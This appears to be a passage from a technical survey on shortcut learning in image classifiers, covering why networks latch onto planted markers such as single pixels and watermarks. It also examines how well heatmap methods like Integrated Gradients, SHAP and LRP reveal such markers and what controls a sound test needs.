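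The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Lim and colleagues describe the best linear fit to the training data, while Hermann and colleagues define bias as the difference between a model's reliance on a feature and the best classifier's. Lim and colleagues also show that the preference can persist under methods that control the margin, such as spectral decoupling. They conclude that the tendency towards large margins, which Puli and colleagues blamed for shortcut learning, is not the only major cause.

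### Availability in photographs

Hermann and colleagues used versions of the Waterbirds photographs in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and they varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18 became more accurate on pictures where the bird and background matched and less accurate where they did not. The best possible classifier's accuracy would have changed far less. The same happened with celebrity photographs, where the task was to predict the label "attractive" and the other cue was a smile.

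They then changed how easy the backgrounds were to use. Accuracy on mismatched pictures rose when they enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background. Blurring the background or adding noise to it also made the network rely more on the bird. These changes isolate availability less well than the amplitude setting in the artificial data, because a background with most of its patches missing is harder for anyone to identify, so its predictivity may have fallen too.

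The manipulations had similar effects on a larger network that was pretrained on ImageNet and needed only a new output layer. Hermann and colleagues nevertheless think pretraining helps, perhaps because the network has already learned to ignore some kinds of variation.

Other experiments made several cues equally predictive and recorded which one the network used. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports a consistent order of preference across three very different types of network. Colour was a strong cue on simple drawn shapes. On photographs of faces, the networks generally used ethnicity more than gender and gender more than age, which the paper attributes to skin colour. None of these three cues fully accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on data where all the cues agreed, so the networks had probably found a fourth, unlabelled cue.

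*Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) suggests that training time may explain such preferences. Its networks preferred a low-level cue to symbols, which took by far the most passes through the data to learn. When the experimenters made the low-level cue wrong in some examples, the networks began to use the symbols as well.

Texture is the most familiar example of an available cue, and Hermann and colleagues cite the finding that networks trained on ImageNet classify objects by texture more than by shape. That finding comes from pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that such forced choices are misleading. They instead suppressed shape, texture and colour separately, and concluded that convolutional networks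 have no inherent bias towards texture. The cue a network follows when two cues conflict may therefore not be the one whose removal would reduce its accuracy most.

### How small a marker can be

If a larger object is more available, a tiny marker should compete poorly with an animal that fills half the picture. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, tested this with a marker of a single pixel. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures to 224 by 224 pixels and replaced one of the 50,176 pixels in each. The pixel's position and colour varied slightly from picture to picture around values that depended on the class. They used two standard convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-101, both pretrained on ImageNet.

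With the pixel in its usual place, both networks were almost perfect on test pictures. When each class had another class's pixel, accuracy fell to chance or below. Without any pixel, accuracy was close to chance for VGG-16 and somewhat better for ResNet-101. *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2019) had reported an even clearer result with a pixel that was identical in every picture of a class. Accuracy was nearly perfect with the right pixel and at chance with none. With a swapped pixel it was zero, because the answers followed the pixel.

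Learning about shape from other classes did not stop VGG-16 from relying on the pixel. In one experiment only three of the ten classes had a pixel, and the network reached nearly 90% on the seven classes without one. On the other three it was almost perfect with the pixel and below chance without it. Learning the ordinary pictures first did not prevent this reliance either. VGG-16 reached nearly 90% accuracy on them, then trained on the same pictures with a pixel in each. Afterwards it scored close to chance on pictures without the pixel.

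Malhotra and colleagues also put the pixel in only some of the training pictures. When 90% of the pictures had it, accuracy on pictures without it was about 70%, compared with about 90% for a network trained without the pixel. When 70% of the pictures had it, the gap was smaller but still there. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights meant to encourage more general solutions, made the results worse.

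One explanation for the lost 20 points is that the network preferred the pixel. Another is that it had less to learn from. Only about 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures had no pixel, and the network would have learned little about shape from the others once it could classify them by their pixel. Training a network on 5,000 ordinary pictures alone would show how much of the loss comes from having fewer pictures to learn shape from.

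Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, used a single pixel to make pictures useless to anyone who trains on them without permission. They searched for the best pixel for each class in CIFAR-10, at its original size of 1,024 pixels per picture. For every position and each of eight extreme colours, they calculated the average difference between the new colour and the original across the class, then divided it by the variance of that difference. A high value means the change is large in nearly every picture.

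| Network | Trained on ordinary pictures | Trained with one pixel changed |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 70.27% | 22.19% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.01% | 15.56% |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.10% | 11.45% |
| CVT-7-4 (a vision transformer) | 87.46% | 18.21% |

The table gives accuracy on unmarked test pictures, where guessing would score 10%. Wu and colleagues also applied the pixel changes to other pictures, and ResNet-18 predicted the class linked to the change 72.43% of the time. This may understate its reliance on the pixel, since adding the same change to a different picture does not give exactly the same colour.

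The intended feature was still present in the marked pictures, since a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary pictures classified 99.52% of the marked training pictures correctly. But at 90% training accuracy, the network trained on marked pictures was much closer to its starting weights than the one trained on ordinary pictures, so the rule based on the pixel was closer to where training began than the rule based on the intended feature.

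These results also show that size alone does not determine how easily a network can use a feature. A single pixel is tiny, but its position is nearly fixed, its colour is consistent, and the network needs hardly any processing to use it. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, the pixel has a small amplitude and almost no nesting, whereas the shape of an animal has a large amplitude and is deeply nested. Their condition for ReLU networks does not cover this case because it compares features that differ only in amplitude and predictivity.

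Malhotra and colleagues made the pixel much less available by replacing the first layer of VGG-16 with 64 fixed Gabor filters, which respond to edges and bars of a certain width and direction, much like cells in the early visual system of mammals. With filters tuned to patterns at least four or five pixels wide, accuracy was about the same whether an image had the right pixel, the wrong one or none. But accuracy on ordinary pictures was about 70% instead of 95%, partly because the network could no longer use colour. The researchers point out that a marker large enough to pass through the filters would still work.

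### How the amount of data changes the winner

Neither amplitude nor nesting refers to the number of training examples. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, bring it in by treating learning as compression. Someone who wants to transmit the training labels in as few bits as possible can send a rule for predicting them and then pay extra for every label that the rule predicts badly. The cost of rule $p$ on $N$ examples, apart from a constant that is the same for all rules, is

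$$J(p) = L(p) + N\,D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule in bits and $D(p)$ is its average excess cost per label, compared with the best possible predictor. The theory says that a network trained on $N$ examples behaves like the rule with the lowest total.

Suppose a marker rule is 100 bits long and loses 0.3 bits per label, while the intended rule is 1,000 bits long and loses nothing. With 1,000 examples, the marker rule wins because its total is 400 bits and the intended rule's is 1,000. The totals are equal when $100 + 0.3N = 1{,}000$, at $N = 3{,}000$, and above that the intended rule has the smaller total. If the marker is perfect, its rule also loses nothing per label, so its total stays at 100 bits and it wins at every $N$. More data from the same source therefore helps only when the marker is sometimes wrong.

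Marty and colleagues estimated the length of a rule by training networks on growing amounts of data in which only one feature was informative. They added up the extra loss on new examples until the network had learned the feature. By this measure, a rule is short if a network learns it from few examples, so rule length is closely related to availability.

The first experiment tested the theory on handwritten digits. The task was to tell 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and each digit's colour matched its label 75% of the time. A rule based on colour has a loss of about 0.81 bits per label, but it is very easy to learn. As predicted, networks trained on small sets relied on colour, while those trained on larger sets relied on the digit.

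The second experiment reversed the roles. The experimenters flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit could predict at most 85% of them correctly. Red marked the "high digit" label in half the data and the "low digit" label in the other half, so colour alone was useless. The last column of pixels held a black-and-white watermark from one of two banks of 50 random patterns, and the bank indicated which colour code applied. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could combine watermark and colour to predict every label, including the flipped ones. The networks relied on the digit when trained on moderate amounts of data, but switched to the watermarks when trained on more.

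Larger banks delayed this second switch, and a less reliable colour cue made the first one happen earlier, as the theory predicts. Across all settings, the predicted and measured switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The predictions rely on training networks on each feature separately, so the result mainly shows that separate learning curves are enough to predict which feature wins when both are present. The networks had only two hidden layers, because estimating rule lengths takes many training runs. The theory predicts an abrupt switch because it only considers rules that use one set of features at a time, but the networks moved gradually from one feature to the other around the predicted point.

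The formula can also explain the network that lost its ability to recognize its classes after the pixel appeared. That network already had the intended rule, so the rule's length should have mattered little. But the network was right on only about 90% of new pictures, and using the pixel removed the remaining errors. If the errors added 0.3 bits per label (an invented figure), they would total 15,000 bits over 50,000 pictures, far more than a rule about ten pixels should need.

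### The variance account

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) compare features by how much of the variation in the data each explains. In their dataset of coloured digits, 90% of the low digits were red and 90% of the high digits were green. They split the pictures by colour and measured how far the two group averages were from the overall average, then did the same for low and high digits. Colour explained 25.43% of the total variance and the digit group 16.61%. The feature that explains more variance has the advantage early in training, because the network's first large updates follow the main directions of variation.

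This also suggests why noise in the input can strengthen a shortcut, as it did in their experiments. They model the similarities between training examples as a few strong patterns plus random noise of size $\sigma$. With many examples, a pattern of strength $\beta$ can't be recovered from the noisy data if $\beta \le \sigma$. If it is stronger, the squared overlap between the true pattern and the recovered one is $1-\sigma^2/\beta^2$. For example, if a marker has strength 3 and the intended feature has strength 1.2 (again invented numbers), a noise level of 1 gives squared overlaps of 0.89 for the marker and 0.31 for the intended feature. At a noise level of 1.5, the marker's squared overlap is still 0.75, but the intended feature can't be recovered.

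For the rest of training, Li and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread through a population. The players are the training examples. Each example's strategy is to change the network's weights through either the part that detects the intended feature or the part that detects the shortcut, and its payoff is the resulting drop in its own loss. They prove that the whole population ends up with the shortcut strategy if every update uses all the examples, and with the intended strategy if updates use small random batches. Small batches help the rarer strategy because an example that uses it can be in a batch where that strategy is more common than in the whole data set.

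The theorems depend on strong assumptions. The network must already contain separate parts for the two features, and every example must follow one of two fixed strategies. The theory's batches also match real ones only approximately. Li and colleagues checked the first assumption on a network with 32 units in its last hidden layer and found three units that carried the digit and one that carried the colour.

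The evidence on batches is modest. Networks trained on all the examples at once scored 97.10% on test data with the same colour pattern, and networks trained in batches of 128 scored 98.06%. Colour is wrong for 10% of these pictures. Even if every error was on one of these exceptions, the full-batch networks got about 71% of them right and the others about 81%, so both had learned a lot about digits. The gradients show a clearer contrast, as they still separated the pictures by colour after full-batch training and by digit after training in batches.

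### Where the accounts disagree

All of these accounts predict that a conspicuous, simple marker can win over a more reliable feature, but they differ on what makes a marker simple. The variance account fits the single pixel poorly, because one pixel accounts for very little of the variation in a photograph. It also doesn't explain the marker in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR experiments, where every input number has the same size and variance. The rule-length and nesting accounts explain both cases better, because a network can use the pixel or the XOR marker almost directly.

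The three accounts also differ on which changes to training should matter. The compression account predicts that a larger training set can change which feature wins, but it has no term for batch size. In the game-theory account, batch size is decisive. Hermann and colleagues' condition includes neither quantity. Changing the batch size with the data held fixed, and then the amount of data with the batch size held fixed, would distinguish between these predictions, provided that each network trains until its loss stops falling.

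The effect of noise on a network's reliance on a shortcut seems to depend on where the noise is added. When Li and colleagues added noise to the whole input, which hurts the weaker feature most, their networks relied more on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues added noise only to the background, leaving the bird clear, and their networks relied less on the background.

### When a network ignores the marker

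A marker can fail because it is too hard to learn from the available data, as happened with the bank of 100 watermarks in a small training set. It can also fail because the network's design filters it out, as the Gabor filters did with the pixel. An imperfect marker that is less reliable than the intended feature can lose influence as the training set grows.

An experimenter can also weaken a marker by accident. In another experiment, Malhotra and colleagues turned random pixels black or white, at a rate between 3% and 6% set by the class. Both networks relied on this noise when the pictures were enlarged. On the original 32-by-32 pictures, the same rates gave a much weaker cue, and the usual results returned only after the experimenters strengthened the cue. If the ten rates were evenly spaced, neighbouring classes differed by about 170 altered pixels in a large picture, with chance variation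 of around 40 or 50. In a small picture they differed by three or four, with chance variation of five to eight, so the number of altered pixels no longer identified the class reliably.

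## Do heatmaps show a marker that the examiner already knows about?

Suppose an examiner plants a marker and confirms, by editing pictures, that the model relies on it. The examiner can then grade a heatmap with a short program that measures how much importance falls on the marker. This is an easy test because the examiner knows exactly where to look, but a heatmap can still miss a marker that the model relies on or highlight one that the model doesn't rely on. Experimenters need to check for both errors, since a heatmap that highlighted every marker would pass a test for misses alone.

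### What the other heatmap methods compute

The gradient map shows how fast the score changes with each pixel, and Grad-CAM does something similar with the feature maps of a late layer. Several other methods are designed to divide the score itself among the pixels.

Integrated Gradients compares the picture $x$ with a baseline $b$, usually a black image. It moves from the baseline to the picture in small steps, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in that pixel:

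$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b+t(x-b)\big)\,dt.$$

The importance values for all the pixels add up to $f(x)-f(b)$, the difference between the model's scores for the image and the baseline. A pixel that is the same in both gets zero importance, however much the model depends on it.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are parts of the picture and the winnings are the score. A part's value is the average change in the score when that part joins the others, over every order in which the parts could join. With only two parts, a marker $M$ and the rest of the picture $O$, the marker's value is

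$$\phi_M = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(M)-f(\varnothing)+f(M,O)-f(O)\big].$$

If the score is 0 with nothing visible, 6 with the marker alone, 2 with the rest alone and 7 with both, the marker gets 5.5 and the rest gets 1.5. A real picture has far too many parts for the full calculation, so software estimates it. Some versions treat each patch as one part. Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the picture.

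Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind the heatmaps of the horse photographs, starts with the score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides what it has received among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j.$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance that $j$ has received. The variant LRP-ε adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. LRP-αβ handles positive and negative contributions separately and usually counts the positive ones twice as heavily.

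Deconvolution works backwards through the network much as the gradient does, but with a different rule at each ReLU. The gradient does not pass through a ReLU whose input was negative for this picture. Deconvolution instead sets negative values in the backward signal to zero. Guided backpropagation applies both rules.

The experiments below also use LIME and SmoothGrad. LIME hides random sets of patches, records the score each time, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the score from which patches are visible. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the picture.

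### Making the marker indispensable

A heatmap that misses a marker is wrong only if the model uses that marker. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, re-examined an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the label. They found that a network could reach high accuracy from the animals alone, from the backgrounds alone or from both. A heatmap that highlighted the dog could therefore have been right even though the benchmark would have counted it as wrong.

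They solved this by making the intended feature less useful. They kept each picture's label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise, so no classifier that ignores the marker can have an expected accuracy above $\max(r, 1-r)$. At $r=0.5$, the animal in the picture gives no information about the label. They then added the marker to every picture whose new label was positive. On 200 test pictures, a network that guessed would have less than one chance in $10^{40}$ of reaching 95% accuracy, so a network that does reach it must be using the marker.

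A marker's absence can also be evidence, as it was on Birchfield's clean images, so Zhou and colleagues counted importance as correct anywhere a marker could have been.

They trained 100 networks from scratch to tell similar species of bird apart. Each network had one of five planted cues: a watermark, blurring, a change in brightness, a shift in hue or pixel noise. Seventy percent of the networks were more than 95% accurate, and a correct map of these should put nearly all its importance inside the altered region. None of the five methods they tested (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) did so consistently. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of the importance inside regions that covered 40% of the picture, where a random map would have put 40%.

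The maps often showed a watermark's presence better than its absence. LIME has this limitation because it hides patches of the image, which can remove a watermark but cannot add one.

Another problem was that no method was reliably good at showing faint cues. Zhou and colleagues trained groups of five networks that differed only in how visible the cue was, which for watermarks meant the size of the lettering. SHAP gave larger watermarks more importance, but the other combinations of method and cue had no consistent trend. A heatmap would be most useful for faint cues, because people are least likely to notice them on their own.

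They also tested partial reliance by raising $r$, so that the birds became informative again. The Shapley formula gives the share of the credit for accuracy that the marker should get. Accuracy is 0.5 with nothing visible, about 1 whenever the marker is visible, and at most $r$ with the bird alone. The marker's value is then at least $\tfrac12[0.5+(1-r)]$ out of a total of 0.5, so its share should be at least $1.5-r$, or 70% at $r=0.8$. With watermarks, the share that SHAP gave the marker fell as $r$ rose, as it should, and plain gradients stayed close to the expected range on pictures that had the watermark. With the other cues, even SHAP did not follow the pattern.

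These scores are lower than a person looking at the maps would give. If a watermark covers 4% of a picture and each of its pixels has ten times the importance of any other pixel, it stands out clearly but has only 29% of the total importance. A low share can come from faint noise spread over the rest of the map, so it does not prove that an examiner would overlook the marker.

### Chest X-rays and a classifier built to be interpretable

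In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) planted cues in chest X-rays used to diagnose an enlarged heart. The cue was a hospital tag in a lower corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted strip that hid the bottom of the image. Each cue appeared in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images and in none of the negative ones.

They applied five tools to an ordinary network after training: guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and Gifsplanation, which generates a version of the image that would get the opposite diagnosis. They compared these with Attri-Net, a classifier designed to be interpretable. Attri-Net generates a map for each disease, then uses a simple logistic regression to make the diagnosis from that map. The other tools produce their maps after the diagnosis.

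The main score was the share of the cue's pixels that ranked in the heatmap's top 10%. SHAP did extremely well on the hospital tag but poorly on the bright lines, probably because it works with patches, and a patch can cover a small tag but not a thin line. Attri-Net had the best overall balance and was the only method that showed the lines in a form people could easily interpret. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the training data contained the cue.

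The way Sun and colleagues chose their test images weakens that last result as evidence that tools highlight markers the model doesn't rely on. They scored only images whose diagnosis changed when they added or removed the cue. If adding a tag changes the diagnosis, the model's output depends on the tag for that image, even if no training image had a tag. Yet they expected a perfect tool to score zero on the model trained without cues. Some of the differences between tools may also depend on this selection, which left no images for some of the models trained with the cue on every positive image.

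The result for Attri-Net is encouraging, but it comes from one design tested on one disease. The logistic regression is easy to follow, but the generator that draws the map is a deep network. The map therefore shows which pixels went into the diagnosis, but not why the generator marked them.

### The same watermark in three training sets

Clark and colleagues tested whether heatmaps highlight a marker that gives no information about the label. They used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels, and a translucent white watermark with a logo and lettering. In the tied training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced set, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, and in the unmarked set none did. They trained small convolutional networks on each set, with five random divisions of the data and five random starting points.

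The table gives each model's AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Training set | Tied test set | Balanced test set | Unmarked test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Unmarked | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The tied model clearly relied on the watermark, but not exclusively. A model that used only the watermark would score 0.80 on the tied test set and 0.50 on the balanced one. The tied model's reliance was much weaker than in Birchfield's white-square experiment, where the marker perfectly predicted the label.

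Clark and colleagues then made two versions of every unmarked test picture, with and without the watermark, and computed heatmaps for both using Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, deconvolution, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. Their score is the average importance of the watermark's pixels divided by the average importance of all pixels. For comparison, they scored a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector that compares each pixel with its four neighbours and doesn't use the model.

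These are the scores for watermarked cats. Those for dogs are mostly a little lower.

| Method | Tied model | Balanced model | Unmarked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Laplace filter (no model) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

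Without the watermark, the same area scored between 0.99 and 1.24. Across all three models, whether the test picture had the watermark explained from 45% (deconvolution) to 67% (LRP-ε) of the variation in scores. When Clark and colleagues compared only the tied and balanced models, the training set explained 2% to 3% of the variation.

The ranking of the models is a bigger problem than the small differences between their scores. Every method gave the watermark its highest importance score in the model trained without watermarks. An examiner who ranked the three models by these scores would suspect that model first.

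The figure of 2% to 3% is low partly because it covers pictures with and without the watermark, and the large difference between those two groups leaves little variation for the training set to explain. The published averages and standard errors imply that, among watermarked cats alone, the difference between tied and balanced training accounts for about 11% of the variation with Integrated Gradients and 19% with LRP-αβ. The maps therefore contain some information about what the model learned, but an examiner with one model and nothing to compare it with could not tell whether a score of 1.8 was high.

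A second experiment changed the brightness of whole pictures in a task of telling animals from vehicles. In the training set that tied brightness to class, half the animals were darker than normal and half the vehicles were brighter. The model trained on this set had an AUROC of 0.97 on data with the same tie, but only 0.64 on balanced data. Every explanation method except deconvolution assigned more importance to the lightness values in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, whichever set the model had trained on.

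Clark and colleagues conclude that the brightness or contrast of a structure in the test picture influences these heatmaps far more than what the model has learned does. This is consistent with an earlier benchmark, *XAI-TRIS*, in which Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) hid T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in noisy images and tested sixteen methods on three types of model. Popular methods often picked out the blocks no better than edge detectors or random maps did.

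### Inverting the colours

To separate the effect of brightness from that of edges, Clark and colleagues repeated the watermark experiment with inverted pixel values, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. The watermark now had low values instead of high ones, but its edges were just as sharp.

Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated Gradients gave the same result for the tied and balanced models but showed no visible change for the unmarked model. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more importance, as did the edge detector.

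The formulas explain much of this reversal. Suppose a model's score is $2x$, where $x$ is the brightness of one pixel. If the pixel is nearly white, with $x=0.9$, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero assigns it an importance of $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. After inversion, the pixel's value is $x'=0.1$ and the same score is written $2-2x'$, so the method assigns it $0.1\times(-2)=-0.2$. The picture and the model's score are the same, but the pixel's importance has fallen in magnitude by a factor of nine.

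Both numbers are correct because they are measured against different baselines. The baseline was zero each time, but zero meant black before the inversion and white afterwards, so a nearly white pixel differed a lot from the first baseline and hardly at all from the second. The natural baseline for measuring what the watermark contributes is the same photograph without it, but an examiner can supply that only if they already know about the marker.

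Gradient SHAP behaves similarly because, with a zero baseline and default settings, it estimates the same quantity as Integrated Gradients from a few random points. This is why their scores in the table are almost identical, and the two scores shouldn't count as independent findings. In a ReLU network, LRP-ε also comes close to multiplying each pixel's gradient by its value. Three of the five methods therefore favour bright pixels by design under the usual colour encoding. Deconvolution doesn't multiply by the pixel's value, so its results need another explanation, and sharp edges are the obvious candidate.

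### Features that only cancel noise

A model can also have a good reason to use a marker that gives no information about the label. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, explain this with two measurements. The label $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $\eta$ is random noise:

$$x_1 = z+\eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta.$$

The second measurement is pure noise, so it can't predict the label by itself. But subtracting it from the first gives $x_1-x_2=z$, which always equals the label. For example, if the label is $+1$ and the noise is 3, the measurements are 4 and 3, and their difference is 1. A feature like $x_2$ is called a suppressor variable. It has no statistical association with the label, but it helps the model remove noise from a feature that is associated with the label.

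The best weights are $1$ and $-1$, so a gradient map gives both measurements the same importance. More generally, if the two noises have correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the best model gives $x_2$ a weight of $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times that of $x_1$, which is zero only if the noises are uncorrelated. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, list Integrated Gradients, SHAP, LIME and LRP among the methods that give importance to suppressors. In their medical example, blood pressure predicts a disease and age does not, but a good model may still use age to adjust the reading because normal blood pressure depends on age.

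Highlighting $x_2$ is a false alarm if the examiner wants to find features that predict the label, but it is correct if the examiner wants to find inputs that affect the model's output, because changing $x_2$ alone changes the output. This distinction matters when looking for shortcuts, because a model can legitimately use a balanced watermark to clean up the picture underneath, and forcing it to ignore the watermark could make it less accurate.

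Adding the whole marker can show whether a model has learned to subtract it or treats it as evidence. In the example, extra noise raises $x_1$ and $x_2$ equally and leaves the output unchanged. Similarly, pasting a complete watermark onto a picture should barely affect a model that subtracts it, but should shift the output of a model that treats it as evidence towards "dog". A method that considers each pixel separately cannot make this distinction.

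Wilming and colleagues also describe an alternative that measures how much each feature varies with the model's output across many examples. In the two-measurement example, it gives $x_2$ zero importance because the output equals the label, which is unrelated to the noise.

Suppression does not seem to have been the main cause of the watermark results. If it had been, the watermark should have received more importance in the balanced model, where learning to subtract it would have been useful, than in the unmarked model. All five methods gave it less importance in the balanced model.

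### Does salience drive heatmaps in general?

Two earlier results suggest that heatmaps don't always highlight a marker in the image. None of the plain-gradient or Grad-CAM maps of Birchfield's ordinary model peaked on the white square, and LRP highlighted the copyright tag for only one of the two horse classifiers.

However, Birchfield used a different score from Clark and colleagues, and both results could be true of the same map. The watermark covers 1,983 of the picture's 16,384 pixels, or 12%. At twice the average importance per pixel, it receives about 24% of the total, which leaves 76% for the rest of the picture. The highest point of such a map could easily be on the cat's eye, and the watermark would then count as absent by Birchfield's score. Conversely, a peak on the marker doesn't mean that the marker has most of the importance.

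The methods also differed, since Clark and colleagues tested neither plain gradients nor Grad-CAM. Plain gradients aren't multiplied by pixel values, so they have no built-in bias toward bright pixels. Grad-CAM multiplies by the values in a late layer's feature maps, which can be large wherever the filters respond strongly, so it could still assign high importance to a conspicuous object.

The markers also differed. Birchfield's was a small opaque square in a corner, where it usually covered only background. The watermark had many fine edges and lay across the upper middle of the picture, where it could overlap the animal. It also lowered the AUROC of the model trained without it, from 0.90 on unmarked pictures to 0.87 on the balanced set. Some of the importance assigned to the watermark in that model may therefore have been accurate. Clark and colleagues report the watermark's effect on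 whole test sets, but they don't compare each picture's heatmap with the change in that picture's score.

Later work gives some evidence that some model-based maps are better than edge maps. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, tested seventeen maps on a detector of AI-generated photographs. They included an edge map and a central blob, neither of which uses the detector, and compared every map with random noise. They blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the detector's score fell. On photographs with a local AI edit, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad clearly beat the random map, but the edge map and every version of Grad-CAM did not. If Integrated Gradients had only been finding edges, it should have done no better than the edge map.

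Scoring each map by whether its peak fell inside the edited region gave a very different ranking. The edge map succeeded on 65% of the photographs and Integrated Gradients on 17%. A location score can therefore favour a map that does not depend on the model, if the target regions tend to be conspicuous. These edited regions were not planted markers, though, and nobody had established that the detector relied on them.

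Kuturin and colleagues also found that the ranking depended on the detector. An earlier version of the detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map beat the random one on that version. Their deletion test also has a weakness, because its results can depend on how regions are removed. When they replaced regions with the picture's average colour instead of blurring them, again on the earlier version, one family of maps went from better than random to worse, or the reverse.

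*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) instead compares importance with what is normal for the model. In a classifier that takes both pictures and text, a marker planted in the picture raised the picture's average share of the importance from 39.6% to 74.9%. Measured against a reference group of inputs, the method flagged every picture-marker case in the evaluation and raised no false alarms on inputs without a shortcut, but the groups had at most 15 inputs each. The test would also need to include the marker in a model that had never learned to use it, because the heatmaps in the watermark experiment were most misleading in that case.

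The broad claim that salience drives heatmaps therefore goes beyond the evidence. The watermark experiment shows that several popular methods can give a conspicuous marker high importance whether or not it was informative in training, so a map from one of these methods is not enough to show that a classifier relies on the marker. Clark and colleagues did not test plain gradients, Grad-CAM or larger networks, so the result may not hold for them. The experiment also comes from the same research group as the work on suppressors and *XAI-TRIS*, and none of the later studies described here repeats it with other methods.

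### Control images, control models and control maps

The choice of control can reverse the conclusion. Clark and colleagues report how much the watermark's importance score rose, on average, when they added it to a cat picture. With Integrated Gradients, the rise was 0.78 for the tied model, 0.69 for the balanced model and 1.27 for the unmarked one. The tied model's rise was therefore 0.09 larger than the balanced model's but 0.49 smaller than the unmarked model's.

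The balanced model is the better control for testing whether a map reflects the link between marker and label, because it had seen the watermark but had not learned to associate it with dogs. The unmarked model differs from the model that learned this association in two ways, since the watermark was both uninformative and new to it. Birchfield's ordinary model has the same drawback, but novelty raised importance in the watermark experiment, so it is unlikely to explain why the ordinary model's maps never peaked on the square.

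A sound test needs several comparisons, each of which deals with a different alternative explanation.

| Comparison | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|
| The same picture with and without the marker | The map highlights that place in every picture |
| The marker and an equally conspicuous mark with no link to a label | The map highlights anything conspicuous |
| A tied model and a balanced model | The model responds to the marker but doesn't treat it as evidence for a label |
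| A balanced model and an unmarked model | The map highlights anything new to the model |
| Models trained with the marker at several rates | The map looks the same however much the model relies on the marker |
| The heatmap and an edge map, a central blob and a random map | The score rewards maps that don't depend on the model |

Testing a tool on models trained with the marker at several rates can reveal faults that don't show on a single model. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports that the share of importance on a planted patch rose as the patch became more common in training, as it should. *Hide and Seek* (2026) reports a failure in a tool that explains predictions through named concepts. As a planted shortcut became more common and accuracy on clean pictures fell, the tool should have given the real concepts less importance. On photographs of celebrities it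 gave them more, with a correlation of −0.84 between importance and clean accuracy, mainly because its values rose sharply when the shortcut rate reached 100%.

Every model in these comparisons, including the controls, also needs an editing test. The examiner adds the marker to each picture, records how much the score changes, and checks whether the maps give the marker the most importance in the pictures with the largest changes. Without this test, the examiner can't tell whether a map that gives the marker importance in a control model is wrong or correctly shows that the marker affects the model.

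Neither Birchfield nor Clark and colleagues included a second mark that was as conspicuous as the planted one but had no link to a label, although adding one would be easy. An experimenter could put a white square in one corner of every car picture, and a white ring of the same size and brightness in another corner of half the cars and half the cats. Both marks would then appear in training, but only the square would predict the label. If editing the pictures confirmed that the network responded to the square and not to the ring, a heatmap of a car with both marks should highlight only the square. If it highlighted both equally, it would be showing how conspicuous the marks are. This comparison needs only one model and one picture.

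## Can an explanation tool reveal a marker that nobody has mentioned?

Someone who receives a finished model from another team may not know which marker to add to a picture or look for in a heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who has to approve a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag, but nobody has told her. So she can't measure its spurious score for the tag, and her own X-rays may not contain tags.

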